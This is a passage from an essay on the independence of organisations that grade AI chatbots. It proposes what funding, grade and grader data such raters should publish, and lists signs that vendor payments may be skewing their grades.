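The institute already publishes more than many raters do. Its Claude assessment comes with a report of every test prompt and result, so outsiders could regrade the answers without seeing the product's name. But the institute acknowledges in its ChatGPT assessment that it did not calculate how often its graders agreed. At least three experts reviewed the answer to each mental health prompt, so the institute may already have the scores it needs to calculate this.

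A rater should put the following in a file that anyone can download.

| Data | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Every grade ever given, including withdrawn ones, with dates and product versions | Whether grades change when payments start or stop |
| Each vendor's payments and in-kind support, including through foundations and affiliates, with amounts and dates | Whether larger payments go with better grades |
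| The date when funding talks began | Whether a "before" grade really came before |
| Failure counts and cutoffs as well as letters | Small favours, and scores that cluster just inside a better grade |
| Prompts, answers and each grader's separate scores | Whether new graders agree when they don't know the vendor |
| Why the rater chose each product, and how many attempts it allowed | Whether customers get easier comparisons or more chances |
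| Every change after a vendor's reply, including its direction | Whether corrections mostly help customers |

The rater can hold back some prompts to stop vendors from training on them, and replace graders' names with numbers. It should also keep old method documents online, because an outsider needs them to tell a change in the test from a change in the product.

Several patterns should lower a reader's trust:

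- A vendor's grade improves soon after it starts paying, although the product and the test have not changed.
- Customers do better with this rater than with others, and the vendors that pay most gain most.
- Customers' scores cluster just inside a better grade.
- Poor results for customers disappear or stay "under review" for months.
- The rater names its funders but won't say how much they gave or when.
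- The rater offers one harsh grade for a funder as proof that money never affects its work.
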